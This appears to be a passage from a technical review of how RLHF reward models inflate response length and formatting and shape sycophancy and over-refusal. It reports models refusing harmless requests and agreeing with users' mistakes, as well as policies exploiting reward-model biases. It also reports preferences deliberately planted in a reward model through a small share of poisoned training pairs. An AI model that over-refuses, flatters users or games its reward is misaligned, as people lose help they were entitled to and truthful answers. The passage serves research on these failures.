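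The last row makes that reading doubtful. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight base responses were longer than the responses from the policy trained on the formula, but they did little or no better than ordinary base responses. The annotators were evidently not just choosing the longer text, and training for length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding is improbable under the base policy, so it incurs a large penalty, and the policy may be able to lengthen its responses with a smaller penalty by adding description. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, although the responses were even longer.

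### Intervening at each stage

Singhal and colleagues then changed one part of the process at a time. The table gives the mean output length, in tokens, of each resulting policy.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, for comparison | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rewards rescaled in each batch | 128 | 249 | 82 |
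| Data balanced by length | – | 148 | 82 |
| Mismatched pairs added to the data | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Only comparisons the reward model found hard | 141 | 244 | 97 |

Two further changes, penalizing length and leaving long responses out of the PPO updates, each worked on only one dataset. On the other two, the reward did not rise during training.

Tripling the KL coefficient cut the growth in length on WebGPT from 130 tokens to 20 with the same data and reward model. But the reward also rose much less, and most of the remaining gain came with length. Singhal and colleagues therefore attribute the problem mainly to the reward model. On Stack, most of the changes appear to have failed, but those policies' outputs were still so close to the length cap that their lengths are weak evidence.

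Balancing the data meant discarding pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every length difference. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from .55 to −.09. The resulting policy was the only one to produce shorter responses than its base policy, and the annotators preferred it to the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

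On RLCD, the correlation fell from .67 to .62 after balancing. A reward model can therefore prefer length even when longer responses don't win more often in its training data. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. It learned little from most pairs, and its confident rankings, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. They conclude that a small number of easy examples can dominate what a reward model learns. Another possible explanation is that the RLCD model rewarded something like detail, which would still correlate with length in the policy's responses after balancing.

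The mismatched pairs trained the reward model to prefer a poor answer to the right question over a good answer to a different one. This lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. But a lower correlation does not guarantee shorter outputs. On RLCD, the correlation fell from .67 to .43, yet the policy's outputs grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO.

When Singhal and colleagues instead trained a reward model on harmlessness judgments, the correlation was about −.3 and PPO did not lengthen the responses. This may be because refusals are both short and harmless.

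### When a longer answer is a better one

People often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want one sentence. If so, a length correction that treats all prompts alike will remove useful information along with the bias.

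A test on WebGPT used a different model, Vicuna-7B. Balancing the data reduced the reward model's accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1%. On pairs where people had chosen the longer response, its error rate rose from 19% to 44%, and on the other pairs it fell from 64% to 37%. One would expect both changes from any model that stops favouring length. The drop in overall accuracy shows that length helped to predict people's choices, but length would also help if people simply overvalued it.

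The trained policies provide better evidence. The base policy's responses averaged 198 tokens, and PPO with the ordinary reward model raised this to 261. With the balanced data, the average fell to 125, and GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's responses to these shorter ones by 45% to 25%, with the rest tied. Bu and colleagues' method separates a length score from a quality score and learns how much to weight length for each prompt. Its policy averaged 228 tokens and beat the ordinary one by 37% to 28%. Since its responses were shorter on average, a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain that result.

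The experiment also shows how much the outcome depends on the starting model. With the same source of comparisons, PPO lengthened responses by 32% in this experiment and by 130% in the earlier study.

Some evaluations correct for an automatic judge's bias toward longer responses. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, has a length-controlled version that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, this raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of human votes, from .94 to .98. The correction can be large. In an experiment in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026), it lowered a fine-tuned model's win rate from 25.7% to 17.0%. But if the extra length adds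 useful content, the length-controlled score will understate the improvement.

### Newer reward models

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that people chose the longer response in 58% of test pairs and the shorter in 40%. The remaining pairs were equal in length. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people 80% of the time when they had chosen the longer response and 59% when they had chosen the shorter. These figures imply that the reward model scored the longer response higher in about 64% of the pairs with unequal lengths, while people chose it in 59%.

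The apparent amplification of 5 points reflects only how often the longer response scored higher, not by how much. If a reward model's scores depended only on a tiny bonus for length, it would favor the longer response 100% of the time, so this measure can exaggerate a small preference. The same study found that reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, more slowly up to 200, and not reliably beyond that. A single slope would misdescribe this relationship, and a policy that already writes long answers may gain little reward by making them longer.

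Kim and colleagues rewrote responses to change their length but not their content, and scored them with OpenLLaMA-3B as the reward model. In 47% of 49,861 pairs, most of the rewrites reversed its preference. (This share is probably higher than in ordinary data, because they had selected pairs in which the preferred response was longer.)

Fein and colleagues found that several current reward models penalize wordiness in mathematics. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 75% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 68% when it was wordy. For an older model, making the correct answer wordy raised the figure from 50% to 84%.

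On a broader benchmark, however, the newer models' rewards still had correlations of .27 to .47 with length, pooled across responses to different prompts. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation across the five models was .10, far below the .55 to .72 of the early study. The lower figure is the relevant one because optimization acts on differences between responses to the same prompt.

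### Policies that doubled in length, and policies that did not

Responses can lengthen during training even when reward correlates only weakly with length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model. The trained model's responses on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

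Strong optimization could produce this from a small correlation. In the formula above, if η times the spread of rewards is 10, a correlation of .10 moves the mean length by one standard deviation. The reward model may also favour length more on these prompts than on those Fein and colleagues used.

The training algorithm may also be a cause. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, cites a finding that GRPO itself lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. The usual form of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. The formula Li and colleagues give omits this division, so the explanation may not apply to their run.

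The improvement in quality did not require the extra length. In a second run, Li and colleagues divided each reward by a factor that grew with the response's length relative to other responses to the same prompt. Responses averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as at the start, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, compared with 90.6 for ordinary GRPO. Correcting for length can also shift optimization pressure to other features. Whether the smaller Qwen3-4B improved under ordinary GRPO depends on the benchmark, since its Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 but its AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

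Responses can also grow longer when the reward doesn't come from human preferences. Lamparth and colleagues cite similar growth in models trained on written rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight went to criteria met by including something. Longer responses to the same prompt met more of these criteria.

A strongly biased reward model does not always make a policy's responses longer. Kim and colleagues tested one on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter response, and it agreed with them only 25% of the time. Yet PPO against this reward model barely changed the average response length, from 2,061 to 2,048. The base policy was already wordy, and its win rate also rose by less than three points, so the optimization may have been weak. PPO against a corrected reward model reduced the average length to 1,118 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 17% to 37%.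 The bias showed up here as a failure to shorten responses, which a comparison with the base policy alone would have missed.

DPO can favour length too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO updates raise the probability of winning responses and lower that of losing ones, which encourages verbosity if the winners are usually longer. In the early study, DPO lengthened responses on all three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than those from PPO.

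The source of the comparisons also affects response length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's judgments wrote responses about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs in which the larger model's response automatically won. DPO can also shorten responses. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that average length on Arena-Hard fell from 1,254 to 921 tokens for one starting model and from 580 to 533 for another, while both models' win rates rose.

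## Formatting and word habits: planted and accidental biases

A longer response usually says more, which makes it hard to tell whether a reward model favours length or content. Bolding is easier to isolate because one can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used this to plant a preference for formatting in a reward model and trace its effect on the policy. OpenAI later had to work in the opposite direction, tracing a policy's repeated mentions of goblins back to the reward that encouraged them.

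### Pairs that differ only in format

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven language models to prompts from Chatbot Arena. They made 200 counterfactual pairs by taking answers that contained bold text and removing the bold from a copy of each. They made 200 more pairs for each of several other features, including lists. A reward model that is indifferent to bold should score the bold version higher in about half of the pairs.

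Features such as jargon or vagueness can't simply be deleted, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the responses. Because rewriting can also change a text in unintended ways, for example by making it more fluent, they had it rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again, and compared the two rewrites. Their prompts are worth checking before reuse, because the published prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing agreement with the user, probably by mistake.

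The results of such tests are easy to overinterpret. The reward model FsfairX-Llama-3-8B learned from 700,000 comparisons in which 2.40% of the winning responses and 1.74% of the losing ones contained bold. So when only one response in a pair had bold, that response won at least 58% of the time (2.40 / 4.14, or more if some pairs had bold on both sides). On the counterfactual pairs, the reward model scored the response with bold higher 95.5% of the time.

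A win rate can make a small preference for bold look large, just as it can for length, so this magnification may be smaller than it looks. A reward model that added only 0.32 for bold, which corresponds to a preference of 58%, would choose the bold version in every counterfactual pair. Measuring how strongly this model favours bold would require the average difference between the two versions' scores, which the win rates don't show.

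### Planting a preference

For the planting experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 comparisons and removed those that contained the formatting being tested. They then added a few counterfactual pairs in which the formatted version was always labeled as better, and trained a new reward model on each mixture. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version in the test pairs.

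| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |
| None, but formatted responses left in | 89.0% | 92.5% |

About 500 planted pairs (0.7% of 71,600) were enough to raise the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. That percentage doesn't measure how strong the planted preference was. After filtering, the planted pairs were the only ones in which just one response had bold, and the bold response won every time, so the reward model learned a unanimous preference that no other pairs contradicted.

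The last row comes from a reward model trained on the same kind of data, but with no filtering or planted biases. Its biases were at least as strong as the planted ones, so ordinary comparison data can bias a reward model as much as a deliberate attack.

Filtering appears to work better than the first row suggests. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 57.5% as a bias that survived the removal of all bold text. With 200 pairs, however, the margin of error is about 7 points, and in a later experiment a reward model trained on data filtered in apparently the same way preferred bold only 49% of the time. The larger problem is that deleting every pair with bold or lists removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. An alternative method, which trains separate scores for quality and formatting, lowered the preferences to 50.5% and 53.0% and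 kept accuracy at 72.8%.

### From the reward model to the policy

The first policy experiments used Llama-3-8B-it, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. Before the experiments began, the model used bold in about 43% of its responses and lists in 57%, so the baseline probably included some earlier amplification.

Zhang and colleagues trained this model using DPO with four reward models, and both rates rose every time. One of the reward models had no planted pairs in its data. It preferred lists in 51% of the counterfactual pairs, which was indistinguishable from no preference, yet the policy trained with it used more lists than before. Answers that the reward model favoured for other reasons may also have contained more lists, or 200 pairs may have been too few to detect a small preference.

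Best-of-N sampling had only a modest effect on formatting. With the reward model that favoured both bold and lists, increasing N from 1 to 256 raised the share of responses with bold from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If bold alone had determined the reward, best-of-8 would already have produced it 99% of the time. If rewards are instead normally distributed, with the same spread for responses with and without bold, the observed rise implies a reward gap of only about 0.13 standard deviations. The gap could be larger if the model almost always used bold on some prompts and almost never on others, because selection can't change the formatting when all the candidates share it.

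A second set of experiments started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, which rarely used bold and had been trained on example responses but not on preferences. The reward model's training data contained 0.7% planted pairs for bold and 1.4% for lists.

| Policy | Bold | Change in log-odds | Lists | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.37% | – | 27.0% | – |
| DPO | 4.2% | 2.5 | 44.8% | 0.8 |
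| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 4.6 | 55.6% | 1.2 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 4.4 | 46.9% | 0.9 |
| Another team's iterative DPO, nothing planted | 41.5% | 5.3 | 48.7% | 0.9 |
| Another team's PPO, nothing planted | 7.9% | 3.1 | 57.4% | 1.3 |

Iterative DPO increased the use of bold and lists by similar amounts in percentage points, 27 and 29, but the change in log-odds was almost four times as large for bold. Training multiplied the odds of bold by 99 and the odds of a list by 3.4. The exact figure for bold is uncertain because its base rate, 0.37%, corresponds to only 3 of the 805 test prompts. The true base rate could plausibly be between 0.08% and 1.1%, which puts the change in log-odds between about 3.5 and 6.2. Even 3.5 is well above the change for lists, which was about 1.2.

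The counterfactual pairs did not show this difference. The reward model scored the version with bold higher in 83% of pairs and the version with lists higher in 80%. The reward for bold may have been larger than the reward for lists, or many prompts may have left the policy less freedom over whether to use a list.

The last two rows weaken the case that the planted pairs caused the increase. Those policies started from the same base policy, but their reward models were trained on more data with nothing planted in it. One of these policies ended up using bold more often than any policy trained on the planted bias. No run combined this base policy with an otherwise identical reward model that lacked the planted pairs, so it is unknown how much of the increase the pairs caused.

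### Why iterative DPO went further

Ordinary DPO used 60,000 prompts at once, with responses from the base policy. Iterative DPO split them into three rounds of 20,000 and had the newly trained policy write the responses for each round. After one round, the policy used about as much formatting as the ordinary DPO policy trained on all 60,000 prompts, and its use of formatting increased further in the later rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods that keep sampling from the current policy exploit a reward model's biases more efficiently.

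There is another possible explanation. They also replaced the reference policy after every round, so the KL penalty no longer held the model close to where it had started. If each round reached the optimum for the same reward, the first would multiply the base policy's probabilities by exp(η r), the second would multiply the result by exp(η r) again, and so would the third. Up to normalization, the final policy would be

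π₀(y | x) × exp(3η r(x, y))

which is what a single round with three times the optimization strength would produce. DPO on the best and worst of five responses only approximates this, but the calculation shows that some of the extra formatting could come from a weaker constraint. PPO also used a weaker penalty than DPO, with an initial KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.1. A fair comparison of the methods would need policies at the same KL divergence from the base policy.

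The policies also improved on AlpacaEval, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 10% to 21% with DPO, 33% with iterative DPO and 29% with PPO. But the benchmark's judge is a version of GPT-4, and in the counterfactual pairs GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 80% of the time and the plain one 1%, with the rest tied. Controlling for length does not remove an advantage from bold text, so part of the improvement may reflect the judge's preference for it.

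### Goblins

The researchers in these experiments knew which feature to count, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which nobody did. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

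The company did not find this alarming until GPT-5.4, when the words became more common still. Most of them came from users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response, relative to the average for all responses, was therefore

- with Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
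- without it: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

The first figure is about 78 times the second, but this ratio compares two kinds of traffic and doesn't measure how much training amplified the habit. A model asked to be playful might mention goblins more often even before any training on that personality, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is close to measuring the sign of the reward gap in each dataset, but it is weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness.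 Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same output and scoring both versions would show whether the word itself raised the score.

### A habit outside its original setting

Training applied this reward only to responses generated with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit of mentioning goblins also spread to responses without them. As training progressed, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. For a rare word, this means the log-odds rose by nearly the same amount, as if training had made goblins more likely in general and the instructions had only set the starting rate.

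Changes between released models were less even. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news story with the same title as the company's account, reports increases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 of 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky and 265% for Friendly, or to roughly 40, 8 and 4 times their earlier levels. These figures don't contradict the even spread within training, because they compare two products in everyday use, which may differ in much more than the training on one personality.

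The habit could also return through the fine-tuning data, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples. This reuse makes it harder to attribute an excess to one stage of training. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, and a wider search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which shows why someone needs to read a sample of the matches behind a word count.

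OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's responses fell. The fall doesn't show that the model had changed, because total mentions would have dropped by about two thirds with the same model if responses to the personality's users had started mentioning the creatures at the average rate for everyone else. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward from future training and filtered the creature words out of the data. It also added an instruction to avoid them for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool.

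### The missing figures

OpenAI published percentage increases and shares, but not how often responses mentioned goblins before or after training. An increase of 175% could mean a rise from 1 in 100,000 responses to 2.75 in 100,000, or a rise from 1% to 2.75%, which is a thousand times larger in percentage points.

Converting to log-odds helps only a little. If the word was rare, a 175% increase raises its log-odds by about 1.0, whatever the starting rate. But that change is relative to ChatGPT's previous model, not the base policy, whose rate is also missing. Users' prompts may have changed between the two releases too.

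The account also omits the size of the reward gap, the number of datasets in the audit and the KL divergence of the trained policy, which indicates optimization strength. A reward that favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets could have favoured them slightly or strongly. Without the size of the gap and the KL divergence, nobody outside the company can check whether the reward was large enough to explain the increase. The evidence supports the direction of the effect and its probable source, but it is not enough to calculate an amplification score.

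### Auditing reward models

An audit could find such preferences before anyone trains a policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models for bias toward length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Across these features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 39.4% of the counterfactual pairs. The features' average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

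*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* interprets this as evidence that training magnifies subtle patterns in the data. The opposite signs complicate that reading, since a reward model that exaggerated these people's preferences would have a stronger negative correlation, but their preferences were opposite on average. However, these people did not supply the training data, and their choices on artificial pairs are a different baseline from the choices the reward models learned from. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time.

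The reward models' bias toward jargon is easy to miss if their choices are compared with a 50% baseline instead of with people's choices. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which looks almost neutral, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. If the two had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the pairs. They actually disagreed on slightly more than 50%, so the reward models' choices on these pairs were almost no help in predicting what people preferred.

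Some of the disagreement arises because the annotators disagree with each other. The published agreement score counts a unanimous vote of the three annotators as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. For length, the score was 71.9%, so all three agreed on only about one pair in six. Even a perfect reward model would often disagree with majorities this narrow.

Fein and colleagues' audit of five reward models included a test of hedging. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer and stated the wrong answer plainly, the share of cases in which the reward models ranked the correct answer higher fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both versions of an answer were wrong, the reward models usually favoured the confident one. In mathematics, one model scored the hedged version higher less than 1% of the time.

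They also developed a test that does not require anyone to name a habit in advance. For each of ten language models, it measures how probable a response is under that model, per byte of text, relative to the median for the others. A high value means the response resembles that model's style. Across 4,800 responses, the average strength of the correlation between this value and the reward was about 0.1 for each reward model, and for some individual language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4. A reward model could therefore spread one model's turns of phrase to another. However, the test does not control for quality, so a style may earn more reward because the models that write that way give better answers.

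### What an audit leaves open

Fein and colleagues did not examine whether policies learn these biases, but they say the base policy, the algorithm and the sampling may all affect whether they do. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy either.

A reward model that penalizes hedging can have little effect on a base policy that hedges in 1% of its responses, but it could remove useful signals of uncertainty from many answers if the policy hedges in 40%. An audit on artificial pairs gives the same result in both cases.

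Such an audit also misses any reward for qualities that accompany the feature. This may have happened with lists under the reward model that had seemed neither to favor nor to penalize them. Also scoring the base policy's ordinary responses would reveal such rewards before training.

Neither measurement would have predicted that the policy's habit of mentioning goblins would spread beyond the Nerdy personality. An audit of the Nerdy reward could have shown that it favoured creature words, but that reward did not apply to any other personality. Detecting the spread required counting mentions of goblins in the policy's responses without the Nerdy instructions.

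## Sycophancy and over-refusal: behaviours that depend on the prompt

Measuring sycophancy or over-refusal requires knowing something about the prompt as well as the response, whereas bulleted lists can be counted from the responses alone. "Yes, you're right" is sycophantic only if the user was wrong, and "I can't help with that" is an over-refusal only if the request was harmless.

### A prompt feature in place of a group

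The directional metric fits sycophancy and over-refusal better than it fits length or formatting, because a feature of the prompt can take the place of the group. For sycophancy, the feature is a false belief the user has expressed, and the outcome is agreement. For over-refusal, the feature is an alarming word in a harmless request, and the outcome is refusal. Only the direction from prompt to response matters, because the model doesn't choose its prompts.

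Unlike the use of lists, sycophancy and over-refusal also have a correct rate. That rate is zero, because a model should never endorse a factual error or refuse a harmless request.

A natural way to measure sycophancy is to compare answers to the same question with and without the user's mistaken suggestion, since a model may also give the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. In an invented example, the base policy gives a certain wrong answer 10% of the time without the suggestion and 25% of the time with it. After training, the rates are 8% and 40%. The prompts without the suggestion contribute +.02 to the directional score, because wrong answers were already rarer there and became more so. The prompts with the suggestion contribute +.15, so the score is .17 / 2 = .085. The model has become more accurate on its own but also more sycophantic, while an overall error rate would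 have shown only that it made more mistakes.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that the bias starts with people's preferences. As Shapira and colleagues summarize it, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even when the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators may favour sycophantic responses. Annotators may choose the response that feels more supportive, whatever they believe themselves, or they may share the user's misconception and choose the response that agrees with it. The second reason would matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent annotators would, but they did not test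 this. The thumbs-up ratings behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update are an example, because users were rating answers to their own prompts.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement, using a set of prompts that Sharma's team had built from factual quizzes. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and to correct the user. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all the responses.

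The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger reward model didn't reduce it.

If a reward model scored agreement and correction equally on average, chance differences between the two sets of 64 responses would still put agreement ahead on about half of the prompts. Agreement was ahead on only 30 to 40%, so the reward models scored correction higher more often than not. On some of the prompts where agreement was ahead, the gap may have been due to chance.

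The responses also differed in more than agreement. The instructions for agreeing responses forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, which could make those responses sound more confident or encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been scoring this style, and they did not control for length or tone. Not every prompt contained a mistake, either. In one of their three illustrations, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

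### What an average over prompts hides

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether these gaps predict behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a model trained on example responses but not on preferences. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as their theorems predict. They sorted the prompts using responses from a different model, so the sorting did not depend on the responses they later counted.

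They also compared this model with a public version that had gone through PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts, even though the tested reward models favoured correction on most of them. Its reward need not have been one of the three. But even with the same reward, an average can rise when most prompts favour correction, as an invented example shows. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user's mistake 10% of the time on every prompt. On 35% of the prompts, every agreeing response has a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and on the other 65% it is 0.5 lower. The optimal policies then agree at these rates:

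| η | Prompts favouring agreement | Prompts favouring correction | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 1.6 | 19.8% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 1.5% | 16.7% |

At η = 1.6, the average sycophancy rate is back to its initial value, although the rate has doubled on a third of the prompts and halved on the rest. At η = 4, the average is two thirds above its initial value. A rate of 10% can fall by at most 10 points but can rise by 90, so under strong optimization the minority of prompts where sycophancy increases determines the average. The average reward gap is −0.15 throughout, which correctly predicts the small drop at η = 1 but not the return to the initial value at η = 1.6 or the increase at η = 4.

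The same averaging affects a remedy derived by Shapira and colleagues, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. In its exact form, each prompt has its own penalty, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also gives a version with a single penalty that only keeps average agreement from rising. At η = 1 in the table, this version would impose no penalty because the average has fallen, even though agreement has risen by half on the prompts that favour it.

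Both versions need a way to detect agreement during training. This is harder than checking quiz answers, because people often only imply their beliefs, and a neutral reply can look much like a mild endorsement.

### An over-refusal score worked through

The following figures are invented. The prompts are all harmless, but half contain something alarming, such as the word "kill" in a question about computer processes.

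| Prompts | Refusals before training | Refusals after training | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming but harmless | 8% | 24% | 1.29 |
| Plain | 1% | 2% | 0.70 |

The alarming prompts started above the average refusal rate and the plain ones below it, so the directional score is (.16 − .01) / 2 = .075.

Part of this score reflects the different starting rates. If training had raised the log-odds of refusal by 0.70 on all prompts, refusals of alarming prompts would have risen from 8% to 14.9%, and the score would have been .030, about 40% of the actual .075. The rest of the score arises because training increased refusals more strongly where the wording was alarming.

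The choice of groups matters even more. Suppose one adds an equal number of harmful requests, and refusals of these rise from 60% to 90%. The average rate before training is now 23%, which puts the alarming but harmless prompts below average. Their 16-point rise therefore counts as −.16, as if more over-refusal meant less bias. The score is (.30 − .16 − .01) / 3 = .043, and the only positive term comes from refusals that the developers wanted. It is better to calculate the score on harmless prompts alone and report refusals of harmful ones separately.

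### What the comparisons teach about refusing

To learn that refusing a harmless request is bad, a reward model needs training data that include such refusals and rank them low. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports a case at OpenAI where the data contained too few of these examples. Experienced annotators rated four responses to each of several thousand safety-related prompts, some of them harmless. After the first PPO run on these data, the model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set.

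The team traced the problem to the comparisons for harmless prompts, which contained too few low-ranked refusals, that is, too few mixed pairs. The reward model had apparently extended its preference for refusals from harmful prompts to harmless ones. The safety data was enough to cause this even though it made up only about 1% of the reward model's comparisons.

More recent preference data deliberately include the missing pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes instructing models to refuse safe prompts and labelling these over-refusals as the rejected responses. The chosen responses were ordinary answers that had passed a safety classifier. For harmful prompts, the developers labelled a safe response as chosen and an unsafe one as rejected. Five open models generated candidates for both chosen and rejected responses, and the data included one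 pair per prompt.

Such pairs teach a unanimous preference, like the planted pairs for bold text, so the reward for answering safe prompts could be large. They may work less well on refusals a policy produces by itself, which may not resemble refusals written on instruction. NVIDIA's table of final results includes no refusal benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

### How refusal spreads to similar prompts

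Much of the evidence on over-refusal comes from supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, without a reward model. It shows that models trained to refuse harmful prompts easily start refusing harmless ones too.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how the spread of refusals to harmless prompts depends on their similarity to harmful training prompts. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training prompt. For instance, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions more and more loosely, until only the general aim of obtaining documents was left. The table shows refusals by a Llama 3 model whose previous owners had removed its safety training. Fine-tuning put 20% of the weight on example refusals and 80% on helpful answers.

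| Harmless test prompts | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 4.2 |
| Lightly rephrased | 3.2% | 70.6% | 4.3 |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 4.0 |
| Only the general aim left | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.7 |

Xue and colleagues emphasize that refusals decline as the prompts become less similar to the training data. But the last column shows almost the same change in log-odds for even the loosest versions, which suggests that much of the effect is a general increase in refusing. In a related experiment, the fine-tuned model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before.

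The helpful examples in that experiment were roughly 22,000 ordinary instructions. Replacing them with 248 examples based on the harmless versions of the harmful prompts cut refusals of mathematics problems to 1%. On a hard set of alarming but harmless prompts, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% before fine-tuning. The model also complied with more of the harmful prompts, for example 8.0% instead of 1.4% on one benchmark.

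*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of the spread. A training step on one prompt changes the response to another roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are, meaning the directions in which the two prompts would adjust the model. Harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones remained highly similar in this sense throughout fine-tuning, and refusals of both rose together. Only 1,000 of about 21,000 training examples were refusals, yet the three trained models refused more than 20% of the alarming but harmless prompts.

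The probability of refusing can rise before any refusals appear. In one run, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% early in training, although the overall quality of responses did not decline. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) likewise compares base and fine-tuned models by their average preference for refusing. Such measures can reveal a shift that counting refusals would miss.

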